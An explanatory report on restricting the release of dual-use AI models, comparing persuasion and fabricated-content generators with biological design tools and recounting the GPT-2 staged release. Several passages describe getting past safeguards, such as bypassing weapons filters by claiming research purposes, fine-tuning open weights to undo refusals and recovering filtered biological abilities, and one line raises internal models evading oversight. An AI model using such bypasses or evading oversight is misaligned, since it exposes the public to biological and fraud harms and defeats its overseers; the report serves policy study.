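# Release restrictions for dual-use AI models: persuasion and fabricated content compared with biological design tools

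## What does restricting the release of an AI model mean?

A release restriction is a limit on who may use an AI model, in what form, or for what purposes. Developers set most of these limits, and governments set some. A company may keep a model for its own staff, offer it only to people whose identity it has checked, sell it to the public through a website, or put the whole model online for anyone to copy. These choices differ mainly in how much control the company keeps afterwards.

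The usual reason for restricting a model is that it is dual-use, meaning that people can use its helpful abilities to cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, describes one early demonstration. Researchers took a tool built to make molecules less toxic and, with only trivial changes, made it do the reverse.

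### Uplift, marginal risk and thresholds

The case for restricting a dual-use model starts with uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers measure uplift in laboratory work, for example, by giving one group the model and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A new voice generator that only matches one already free to download adds very little, however convincing its voices are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same rule to any ability that is already cheap and available elsewhere, and adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. A study that uses internet search as its baseline may therefore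 find a large uplift from a model whose release adds almost no marginal risk, because an equally good model is already in circulation. Judging each release only against the last can also be misleading, because a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Some developers add an alert threshold, a lower test result indicating that a model may soon reach a capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was Google DeepMind's first model to reach an alert threshold for chemical and biological risk.

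Tests rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so developers have sometimes applied safeguards while still in doubt. In 2025 OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework also has a higher threshold, "Critical", which calls for safeguards while a model is still in development. By August 2026 the company's models had reached it for cyberattack skills, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

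### From internal use to downloadable weights

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of release, although public argument often treats release as a choice between open and closed. The levels are fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman based them on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control. According to Solaiman, keeping systems closed concentrates power in the few organisations rich enough to build them.

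Staged release, one of the six, is about timing. The developer publishes a model in steps, usually smaller or more limited versions first, and watches for misuse between steps, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected people, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, a programming interface or a download. Vetted access, which companies also call "trusted access" or "managed access", is gating by identity and purpose. Under tiered access, a developer sets the level of access for different users or uses according to risk.

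Toby Shevlane had already named the middle of this range in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, people never hold a copy of the model and use it only through an interface that the developer controls. The developer must restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane's shorter account, GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, presents this as a middle way between publishing a model and withholding it. Withholding a model prevents outside researchers from studying its safety and wastes its beneficial uses. Both Solaiman and Shevlane describe decisions that a developer makes about its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects to leaving these decisions to developers and proposes that regulators administer the tiers.

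The table lists the main options and the powers each one leaves with the developer.

| Release option | What outsiders receive | Refuse a request | Monitor use | Ban a user | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service for vetted users | Outputs only | Yes | Yes, with a checked identity attached | Yes | Yes |
| Public hosted service | Outputs, through an app or website | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the person may open another account | Yes |
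| Public programming interface | Outputs, sent to the customer's own software | Yes | Yes, though the customer's own users are a step removed | Yes | Yes |
| Weights for approved downloaders | The model itself | Only through training that users can undo | No | Only from further downloads | No |
| Weights for anyone | The model itself | Only through training that users can undo | No | No | No |

Internal use leaves the developer with every power in the table, but it still carries risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, extends the company's risk assessment to some models that only its staff use. The concern with these models is that they might evade human oversight.

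A hosted service runs the model on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests and answers, keep a log, limit how much an account generates, close the account, or shut down the service. Meta shut down a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. A programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, works the same way but gives customers more freedom. This sometimes includes fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples.

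People can get around all of these controls. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past filters on weapons questions by claiming a legitimate research purpose or by using alternative terms. Vetting can also fail, because an approved user can share a password or a screen. But a developer who discovers the problem can still respond the same day.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

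A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which together determine what it produces from a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs a copy on their own machine or a rented one no longer needs the developer, so the developer cannot filter or log their requests or close their account. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a repaired version, users can keep running the flawed one.

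Once a model's weights are published, its built-in safeguards do not last long. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests before release, but anyone with the weights can retrain it on examples of the opposite behaviour. Users can also delete the code for any filter included in the download. Developers are trying to make models harder to alter in this way, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but it is still uncertain how well this works against a determined attacker.

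Some developers offer the weights only to people who apply for them. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), distinguish these gated downloads from ungated ones. Solaiman counts the gate as a barrier, but an unreliable one, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor this. Licences that forbid harmful uses have a similar weakness, because the developer has to find out about a breach before it can sue.

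On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a speech generator that can synthesise up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code, explaining on the *VibeVoice* (2025) project page that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. But someone had uploaded a complete copy of the larger version of the model the day before. That copy is available in *vibevoice-models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The collection's maintainers note that the permissive licence Microsoft first attached remains in force. Microsoft's own page still links to the weights of a smaller version.

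When hosting sites remove a model, casual users have more trouble finding it, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier for many of them. A takedown does not stop a motivated person who has kept a copy or knows where to look. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before an open-weight release. Takedowns have the same limits when a closed model's weights leak. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

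The range of release options is not a scale of danger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how much danger open-weight models add compared with closed ones as an unsettled question. Part of the difficulty is that permission to use a model differs from the practical ability to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman and co-authors, therefore also considers the resources a model demands, how easy it is to operate and how useful it is to the person in question. A very large model may be free to download but unusable without many specialised chips, while almost anybody can use a hosted chatbot.

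### Biological weapons, persuasion and fabricated content

How useful these controls are depends on the harm they are meant to prevent. People can misuse dual-use models to help make a biological weapon or to deceive others, but these two misuses have little else in common.

A biological attack would be rare, physical and potentially catastrophic. General-purpose chatbots could contribute by explaining laboratory procedures and troubleshooting them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, could contribute by predicting or designing proteins, genomes or other biological systems. Both kinds of model produce information, but an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.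 Some experts think these obstacles remain serious for a novice. Defenders can also intervene at these steps, outside the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The harm from persuasion and fabricated content follows a different pattern. It is common, spread over many small acts, and hard to trace to anyone. Fraudsters clone the voice of an executive or a relative and ask for money. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Many of the tools cost little or nothing, require no technical skill, and allow anonymous use. The output can cause harm without any laboratory work. The nearest equivalent to that step is distribution, which often costs more than producing the content.

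The evidence on the two harms has different gaps. In biology, researchers have plenty of test scores, but laws and treaties prevent them from testing the whole path to a weapon. They measure harmless substitute tasks instead, and have little basis for turning the results into a probability of attack. Fabricated content has well-documented victims, but nobody has a reliable count of them, partly because embarrassment keeps people and institutions from reporting.

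Persuasion and fabricated content also differ from each other. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, fairly or unfairly. A persuasive argument may consist entirely of true statements, and the reader may know that a machine wrote it. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Fabricated content is AI-generated text, audio, images or video that presents something false as real. It can serve as evidence, and it works because the audience believes it records a real event or a particular person's words. Chatbots and other language models produce persuasive arguments. Voice, image and video generators produce most fabricated recordings, but a language model can also fabricate content, for instance by writing an email in a colleague's name.

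The safeguards for fabricated content and persuasion therefore differ. A developer of an image generator can embed a watermark in every output, or remove sexual pictures from the training data so that the model is worse at making them. Camera makers can sign genuine recordings. These measures have a fairly definite target, but they often fail. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that viewers identified correctly from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Labels have not proved effective against persuasion, which is unsurprising, since knowing who wrote an argument does not refute it.

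Developers would want to stop harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their reasoning and leaves them or others worse off. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence, so a developer has to choose a definition before training a model against it or monitoring for it. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation would also limit some educational, emotional and commercial uses of the same models. A single fraud can combine persuasion and fabricated content, using one company's model to write a script and another's to read it in a cloned voice, and restricting either model would leave the other available.

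## How are biological design tools restricted, and how many actually are?

Biosecurity researchers have proposed detailed rules for who should be able to use biological design tools, but developers restrict very few of them. These tools do different jobs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into. RFdiffusion designs new proteins, such as one that attaches to a chosen target. The genomic model Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can generate new sequences about a million letters long.

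During the COVID-19 pandemic, virologists used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Someone who wanted a more dangerous virus could use the same kind of prediction. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. No published study has done the same with a virus that infects people, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They add that a new sequence is not dangerous just because it is new, since a virus would need several other traits, such as the ability to spread efficiently, to cause large-scale harm.

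### Why rules made for chatbots fit badly

A chatbot mainly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* contrasts this with biological design tools, some of which could make deadlier attacks possible by advancing the scientific frontier, but without lowering the skill an attack requires. The people best able to misuse these tools are therefore trained biologists with a laboratory, who can judge which designs are worth testing.

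The contrast dates from 2023 and has since been weakened by AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could manage the first steps of using a biological tool, which could lower the expertise a user needs. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) raises the possibility that agents could also help people imitate a restricted tool using published papers and open software, or restore abilities that its developer had filtered out.

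Chatbot developers rely heavily on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues explain why this approach transfers poorly to genomic models. A genomic model typically receives a sequence and returns another, with no indication of what the user wants it for. The model cannot judge intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls around it, such as checks on its users and outputs.

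Some rules for chatbots also identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. GovAI considers it an open question whether computing power predicts the risk of a biological tool. Many design tools need only modest computing power and public data, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), so export controls on advanced chips may not reach them either. The leading chatbots come from a few large companies, whereas Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models.

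### Matching access to risk

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a scheme for vetted access that sorts tools into four risk levels. Under this scheme, how closely a developer should check a user depends on the tool's risk level and on whether the user wants to download the full model or only send requests to it through a programming interface.

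| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes whose designs nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
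| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Developers would assign the levels themselves. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, and a developer considers how much its tool could help with each. The level may go up if the model learned from new experimental data, can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. This process is a substitute for a full risk assessment, which would require knowledge of weapons development that most developers lack.

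A tool's level could also change after its release. A general model might start at level 2 because nobody has tested its designs, then need a higher level once researchers elsewhere have made those designs work. By then, many users would already have a copy.

A virologist developing an influenza vaccine at a public university in Senegal, for example, could download a level 1 tool that predicts how proteins interact without giving her name. She could then send requests to a level 2 protein model through its interface without any check. If she wanted to download that model, the host would verify her email address or phone number and check whether she was affiliated with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools. A university email address would normally be enough. If the host did not recognise the university, it could look at the university's website or ask her to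 explain her affiliation.

Later she needs a level 4 tool to study how the virus might change. To use it through an interface, she must give stronger proof of her identity, such as a video call or a government-issued document. She must also show that she belongs to the scientific community, perhaps through her publications, and complete a training module on preventing misuse if one is available. To download the tool, she must also document her project. The host might ask for her grant papers or contact a colleague who knows her plans. Companies that make synthetic DNA often demand more for a dangerous sequence, including a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for software because it supplies no physical material.

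Under this scheme, developers should publish weights openly only at level 1. Vetted users may still download a model at any level, but after that the developer depends largely on the licence. The virologist would be allowed to share the model with other legitimate users at level 2, but not with anyone at levels 3 and 4. As with any downloaded model, nobody would notice if she fine-tuned her copy. For the riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest that a developer could keep the weights on protected computers, where approved users can work with them but not export them. Some interfaces also let users fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, and the host can monitor that training.

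Developers can also make a model available without publishing its weights. If the code and training data are both public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train an equivalent model.

### Restricting the data instead of the model

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argue in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, that a biological model's capabilities depend heavily on its training data, and that governments should therefore control access to the most dangerous new data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the details and defines five Biosecurity Data Levels. Despite the similar name, these are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

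| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
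| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening before access, and the closest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way, through a service called OpenSAFELY. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the weights would also stay inside the environment.

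If her country adopted these rules, the virologist would have to classify her data before collecting any. A committee would review her classification within a guaranteed time, and she could appeal the result. The rules would cover both private and publicly funded laboratories, but not data that already exist.

Bloomfield and colleagues see data controls as a way to make open-weight models safer. Fine-tuning a published model to give it a dangerous ability requires suitable data, so developers have less reason to withhold the weights if those data are hard to get. The argument assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements as well as a virus's genetic sequence to learn how the virus behaves. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach keeps improving.

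Two developers have already tried leaving data out. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, including people, and the developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, excluded viral proteins. Both models performed noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses, which supports the idea that data matter. But neither exclusion was fully effective. Researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had omitted and recovered part of the missing ability, though the result was modest. ESM3 needed no such retraining; Chan and colleagues report that testers got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts, even though its developers had removed sequences of concern.

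The work on Evo 2 supports the case for data levels, since it suggests that controlling data would slow an attacker, at least for viruses whose data are not yet public. The work on ESM3 is less encouraging, because a model that can infer what was left out of its training data may not need the restricted data. Researchers have also tried altering a model's weights to make later fine-tuning less effective. According to Chan and colleagues, this weakens ordinary attempts, but attackers who understood the method recovered some of the ability.

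### Vetting through institutions

A small laboratory that publishes a tool has little capacity to check its users. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that universities and other research institutions do much of this checking. The proposal borrows from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. The main argument is that software can compare a new protein with known toxins and pathogens but cannot reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein would be harmful, and that it is easier to establish whether the user is trustworthy.

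The proposal has three tiers. In the first, the virologist applies through her university, which confirms her identity and vouches for her project. The company or laboratory hosting the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and sets stricter requirements for more capable tools. It also denies access to people on government sanctions lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

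In the second tier, the host screens what the tool produces. The virologist's designs resemble influenza proteins, so the software flags them. A reviewer sees that she declared a vaccine project and lets her continue. The host would look much more closely if the same designs came from a user who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes. In the third tier, the host watches for patterns over time, such as a growing number of flagged designs. A person has to review the evidence before the host suspends anyone. Hosts would also share a list of excluded users, so that someone who lost access to one service could not move to another.

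Output screening here relies on the same software that Feldman and colleagues consider unreliable, which they can defend because a flag only prompts a human to check. A more serious problem is that scientific credentials show competence as well as good standing, and a competent biologist could do the most damage with a design tool. They concede that an insider could misuse a tool slowly and carefully, and that a state could set up a front institution. They expect the scheme to work best against people acting alone.

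The scheme does not work for open-weight models. Feldman and colleagues state that it requires developers not to make their tools open source. They suggest that the US government could use research funding or export controls to keep the most capable tools on hosted services. They set no separate rule for fine-tuning, so a host that offered it would have to rely on the same vetting and monitoring.

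### What developers do now

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the broadest survey of the tools in September 2025. Chan and colleagues count 1,107 tools from 76 countries in its index, while Zakaria, who works at RAND Europe, gives the total as 1,131. Almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

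The index scored 57 of these tools, all state-of-the-art and chosen for variety in task and design. They were selected after a literature search and expert suggestions covering eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. Each tool's score combined its abilities relevant to misuse with its maturity and availability.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of 57 tools its highest rating, "Red", and another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and 82.5% of the 57 had at least one open component. The 57 were picked from the most advanced tools, so these results don't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

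Availability also counted towards the rating, so the high share of open tools in the Red group is partly a product of the scoring. A separate comparison avoids this problem, and it showed no correlation between tools' misuse-relevant abilities and their accessibility. If developers were holding back their more dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to get.

Epoch AI's *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* reports that under 3% of biological models have any safeguards. These safeguards include filtered training data, risk evaluations and refusals as well as access controls, so the share that restrict access can be no higher. However, the most capable models tend to have more safeguards, and this figure gives an obscure academic model the same weight as AlphaFold 3.

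AlphaFold 3 has a form of tiered access. Anyone can use a version of it through Google DeepMind's website, and people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an interface and has published a smaller version for academic research. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a target. Microsoft worked with a biosecurity organisation to set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences can evade the checks on DNA orders.

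Many companies also keep their tools to themselves for commercial reasons. Steph Guerra of RAND notes in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that much of the data and many of the tools at drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary, and that open ones are more worrying. Public surveys largely miss this private work, so they probably understate how much biological AI is not publicly available. But commercial secrecy offers no assurance of safety, because a company can later decide to publish.

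The three schemes for restricting tools and data remain proposals. Carter and Butchello's scheme relies on developers and funders to adopt it voluntarily. Bloomfield and colleagues want a board to run the data levels. The US Congress would have to create it, although research agencies could issue interim rules. Hosts could adopt the customer checks immediately through their terms of service. Of the six organisations that Carter and Butchello studied, three were still working out their approach. Another restricted its datasets mainly so that the scientists who contributed them could publish first.

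RAND is building an online observatory that would keep its ratings up to date. It would include a calculator that developers could use to estimate the risk of their own tools. Neither would require anyone to restrict a tool.

### The cost to science and the problem of unequal access

Most journals and many funders require scientists to share code and data so that others can check and extend their work. One US national laboratory restricted an epidemic model to federal agencies and found that few journals would accept the results. Carter and Butchello answer that hosts should accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, including full access to the weights. They also expect few tools to fall into the higher risk levels.

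They also argue that hosting a tool can widen access, because many biologists lack the skills or computers to run downloaded weights. This is a good reply as long as someone pays for the computers. The experts they interviewed expected a shared platform to be expensive, and even a simple registration system can lapse at an institution with high staff turnover. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure environment that small laboratories can use.

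Feldman and colleagues expect that one more application would cause little delay for legitimate users, since researchers already need approval for laboratory work and grants. Experience with human genetic data gives reason to doubt this, because the committees that control such data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals.

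Delay would matter most during an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception would have to take effect very quickly to be useful. It would also release data about a dangerous virus while many people were studying it, some perhaps with bad intentions.

Checks on whether applicants are legitimate tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello acknowledge this bias, particularly against researchers in poorer countries, and recommend flexible criteria. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automated system, to judge each application. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for any misuse. If an institution refuses, they treat that as a sign that the applicant may be risky, but a university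 might refuse because it does not know the person and has nothing to gain.

Some scientists may not want to register. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that researchers may fear funding cuts or intimidation if their names are attached to certain subjects. Scientists abroad might also distrust a platform run by the US government. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to enforce their rules, one that is neither hostile to scientists nor responsible for funding them. The board they describe would still be American, so it might not reassure scientists abroad.

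## What happened when developers held back text and voice generators?

Most schemes for restricting biological tools are still proposals, but developers have held back text and voice generators since 2019. The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February that year. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made strange mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

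OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and expected the decision only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

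In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced plans to release the model in stages and to share the larger versions with selected partners. The larger versions had more parameters, or weights, and generally wrote more coherent text.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
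| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a stronger detector |

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to buy time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It gave much of the testing to four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to generate text, or both. The negotiations were slow, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) suggested that developers could instead vet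 researchers once and then give them access to several models.

OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose such partners, partly because outside testers may seem to risk losing their early access if they share unflattering results.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2 and software could detect it

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. They had three sizes of the model each continue a real *New York Times* article 20 times, and kept the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those of the two larger models about 75%. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. A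 propagandist with an editor could realistically hand-pick the best samples in this way, but someone who wanted thousands of articles without reading them could not.

Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second test with no human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from one sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two highest scores was not statistically significant. Readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Nobody indicated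 that a machine might have written the stories.

OpenAI cited the small gap in credibility between the two largest models as a reason for releasing the largest. This is reasonable in terms of marginal risk, but only because the 774-million-parameter model was already public. Credibility had increased more between that model and the next smaller one, but Kreps and McCain's report on the second test came out in October, about two months after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model. Neither test compared GPT-2 with a person paid to write propaganda, so neither measured uplift.

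OpenAI also used the time to work on detection. A simple detector based on words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. By November, OpenAI had a better detector that was right about 95% of the time for the largest model. The company considered this too low for a detector used alone. In August, it had estimated that a real system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

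Detectors need to be very accurate because even a low error rate can flag many posts that people wrote. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. Fine-tuning makes detection harder. OpenAI also tried using GPT-2 itself as a detector, and it was right 83% to 85% of the time about one kind of GPT-2 text. Its accuracy fell to 76% on text from a copy that the company had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

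### Misuse and replication

OpenAI monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but most showed little technical understanding and there was no sign that they had written any code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to the media attention that followed OpenAI's announcement, so the warning seems to have interested some people in misuse.

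The lack of visible misuse reassured OpenAI, but it was weak evidence about the full model, which the public could not yet use. Forum monitoring was also unlikely to detect governments or sophisticated criminal groups. OpenAI thought such well-resourced groups were the most likely to misuse GPT-2, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models reproduced the largest version using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students published their weights before OpenAI published its own. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to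 other researchers. According to his *Addendum*, his copy performed significantly worse than the original.

Some companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided not to release a large model, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator about the size of the GPT-2 then available. This is some evidence that the delay influenced others, as OpenAI had hoped. But coordination was poor. OpenAI reported that it could rarely find out how far others had got in replicating GPT-2, and the Brown team repeatedly tried and failed to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details.

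When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, larger language models were already public. The company said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case. The last stage of the delay therefore provided very little protection, whatever the earlier stages had achieved. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by June 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20.

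The harm OpenAI feared eventually occurred, through newer models. In May 2024 the company reported disrupting five covert influence operations that had used its hosted services to write posts and articles, among other things. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them. OpenAI could close the operations' accounts because the models were hosted.

### The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity

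GPT-2 became famous as the model that was too dangerous to release. The press used that phrase, for instance in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), but OpenAI's announcement did not. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that some researchers were accusing the company of withholding the model to generate media hype. MIT Technology Review also found that some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI replied that it was an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research.

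One detail supports the critics. Rowan Zellers, who developed a competing model, noted that OpenAI had demonstrated the full GPT-2 to journalists, while researchers working on defences against disinformation at first got only a weaker version.

But OpenAI's conduct afterwards is hard to explain as publicity alone. It had called the decision an experiment from the beginning, and it spent months negotiating with partners and published their results, including findings that made its original fears look less urgent. OpenAI may still have wanted attention, and it could have briefed defenders before reporters.

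### Grover and the argument for releasing a generator

Zellers's model was Grover, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented in May 2019. It could write a fake news article with a headline, a date and the names of supposed authors. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the full GPT-2. Training it cost about $25,000, and collecting the data cost another $10,000.

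In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked paid raters to judge news and propaganda articles written by people and by the text generator Grover, with 100 articles of each kind. Grover's news articles scored lower than the human-written ones, but when it rewrote articles from propaganda websites, their average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

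Zellers and colleagues nevertheless argued that developers should release such models, because a good generator of fake news is also good at detecting it. They trained several detectors on 5,000 articles generated by Grover, then tested how well each could distinguish new Grover articles from human journalism. The best existing detectors were right 73% of the time, while Grover, after some adaptation, reached 92%. They concluded that if developers keep generators private, defenders will have little recourse against people who build their own.

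Part of Grover's advantage came from its size, since the 92% score was for its largest version and its competitors were several times smaller. When Zellers and colleagues compared detectors of the same medium size on articles written by the largest Grover model, Grover scored 79.5% and a detector based on GPT-2 scored 70.1%. OpenAI's best detector, however, used RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, and it worked better than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity.

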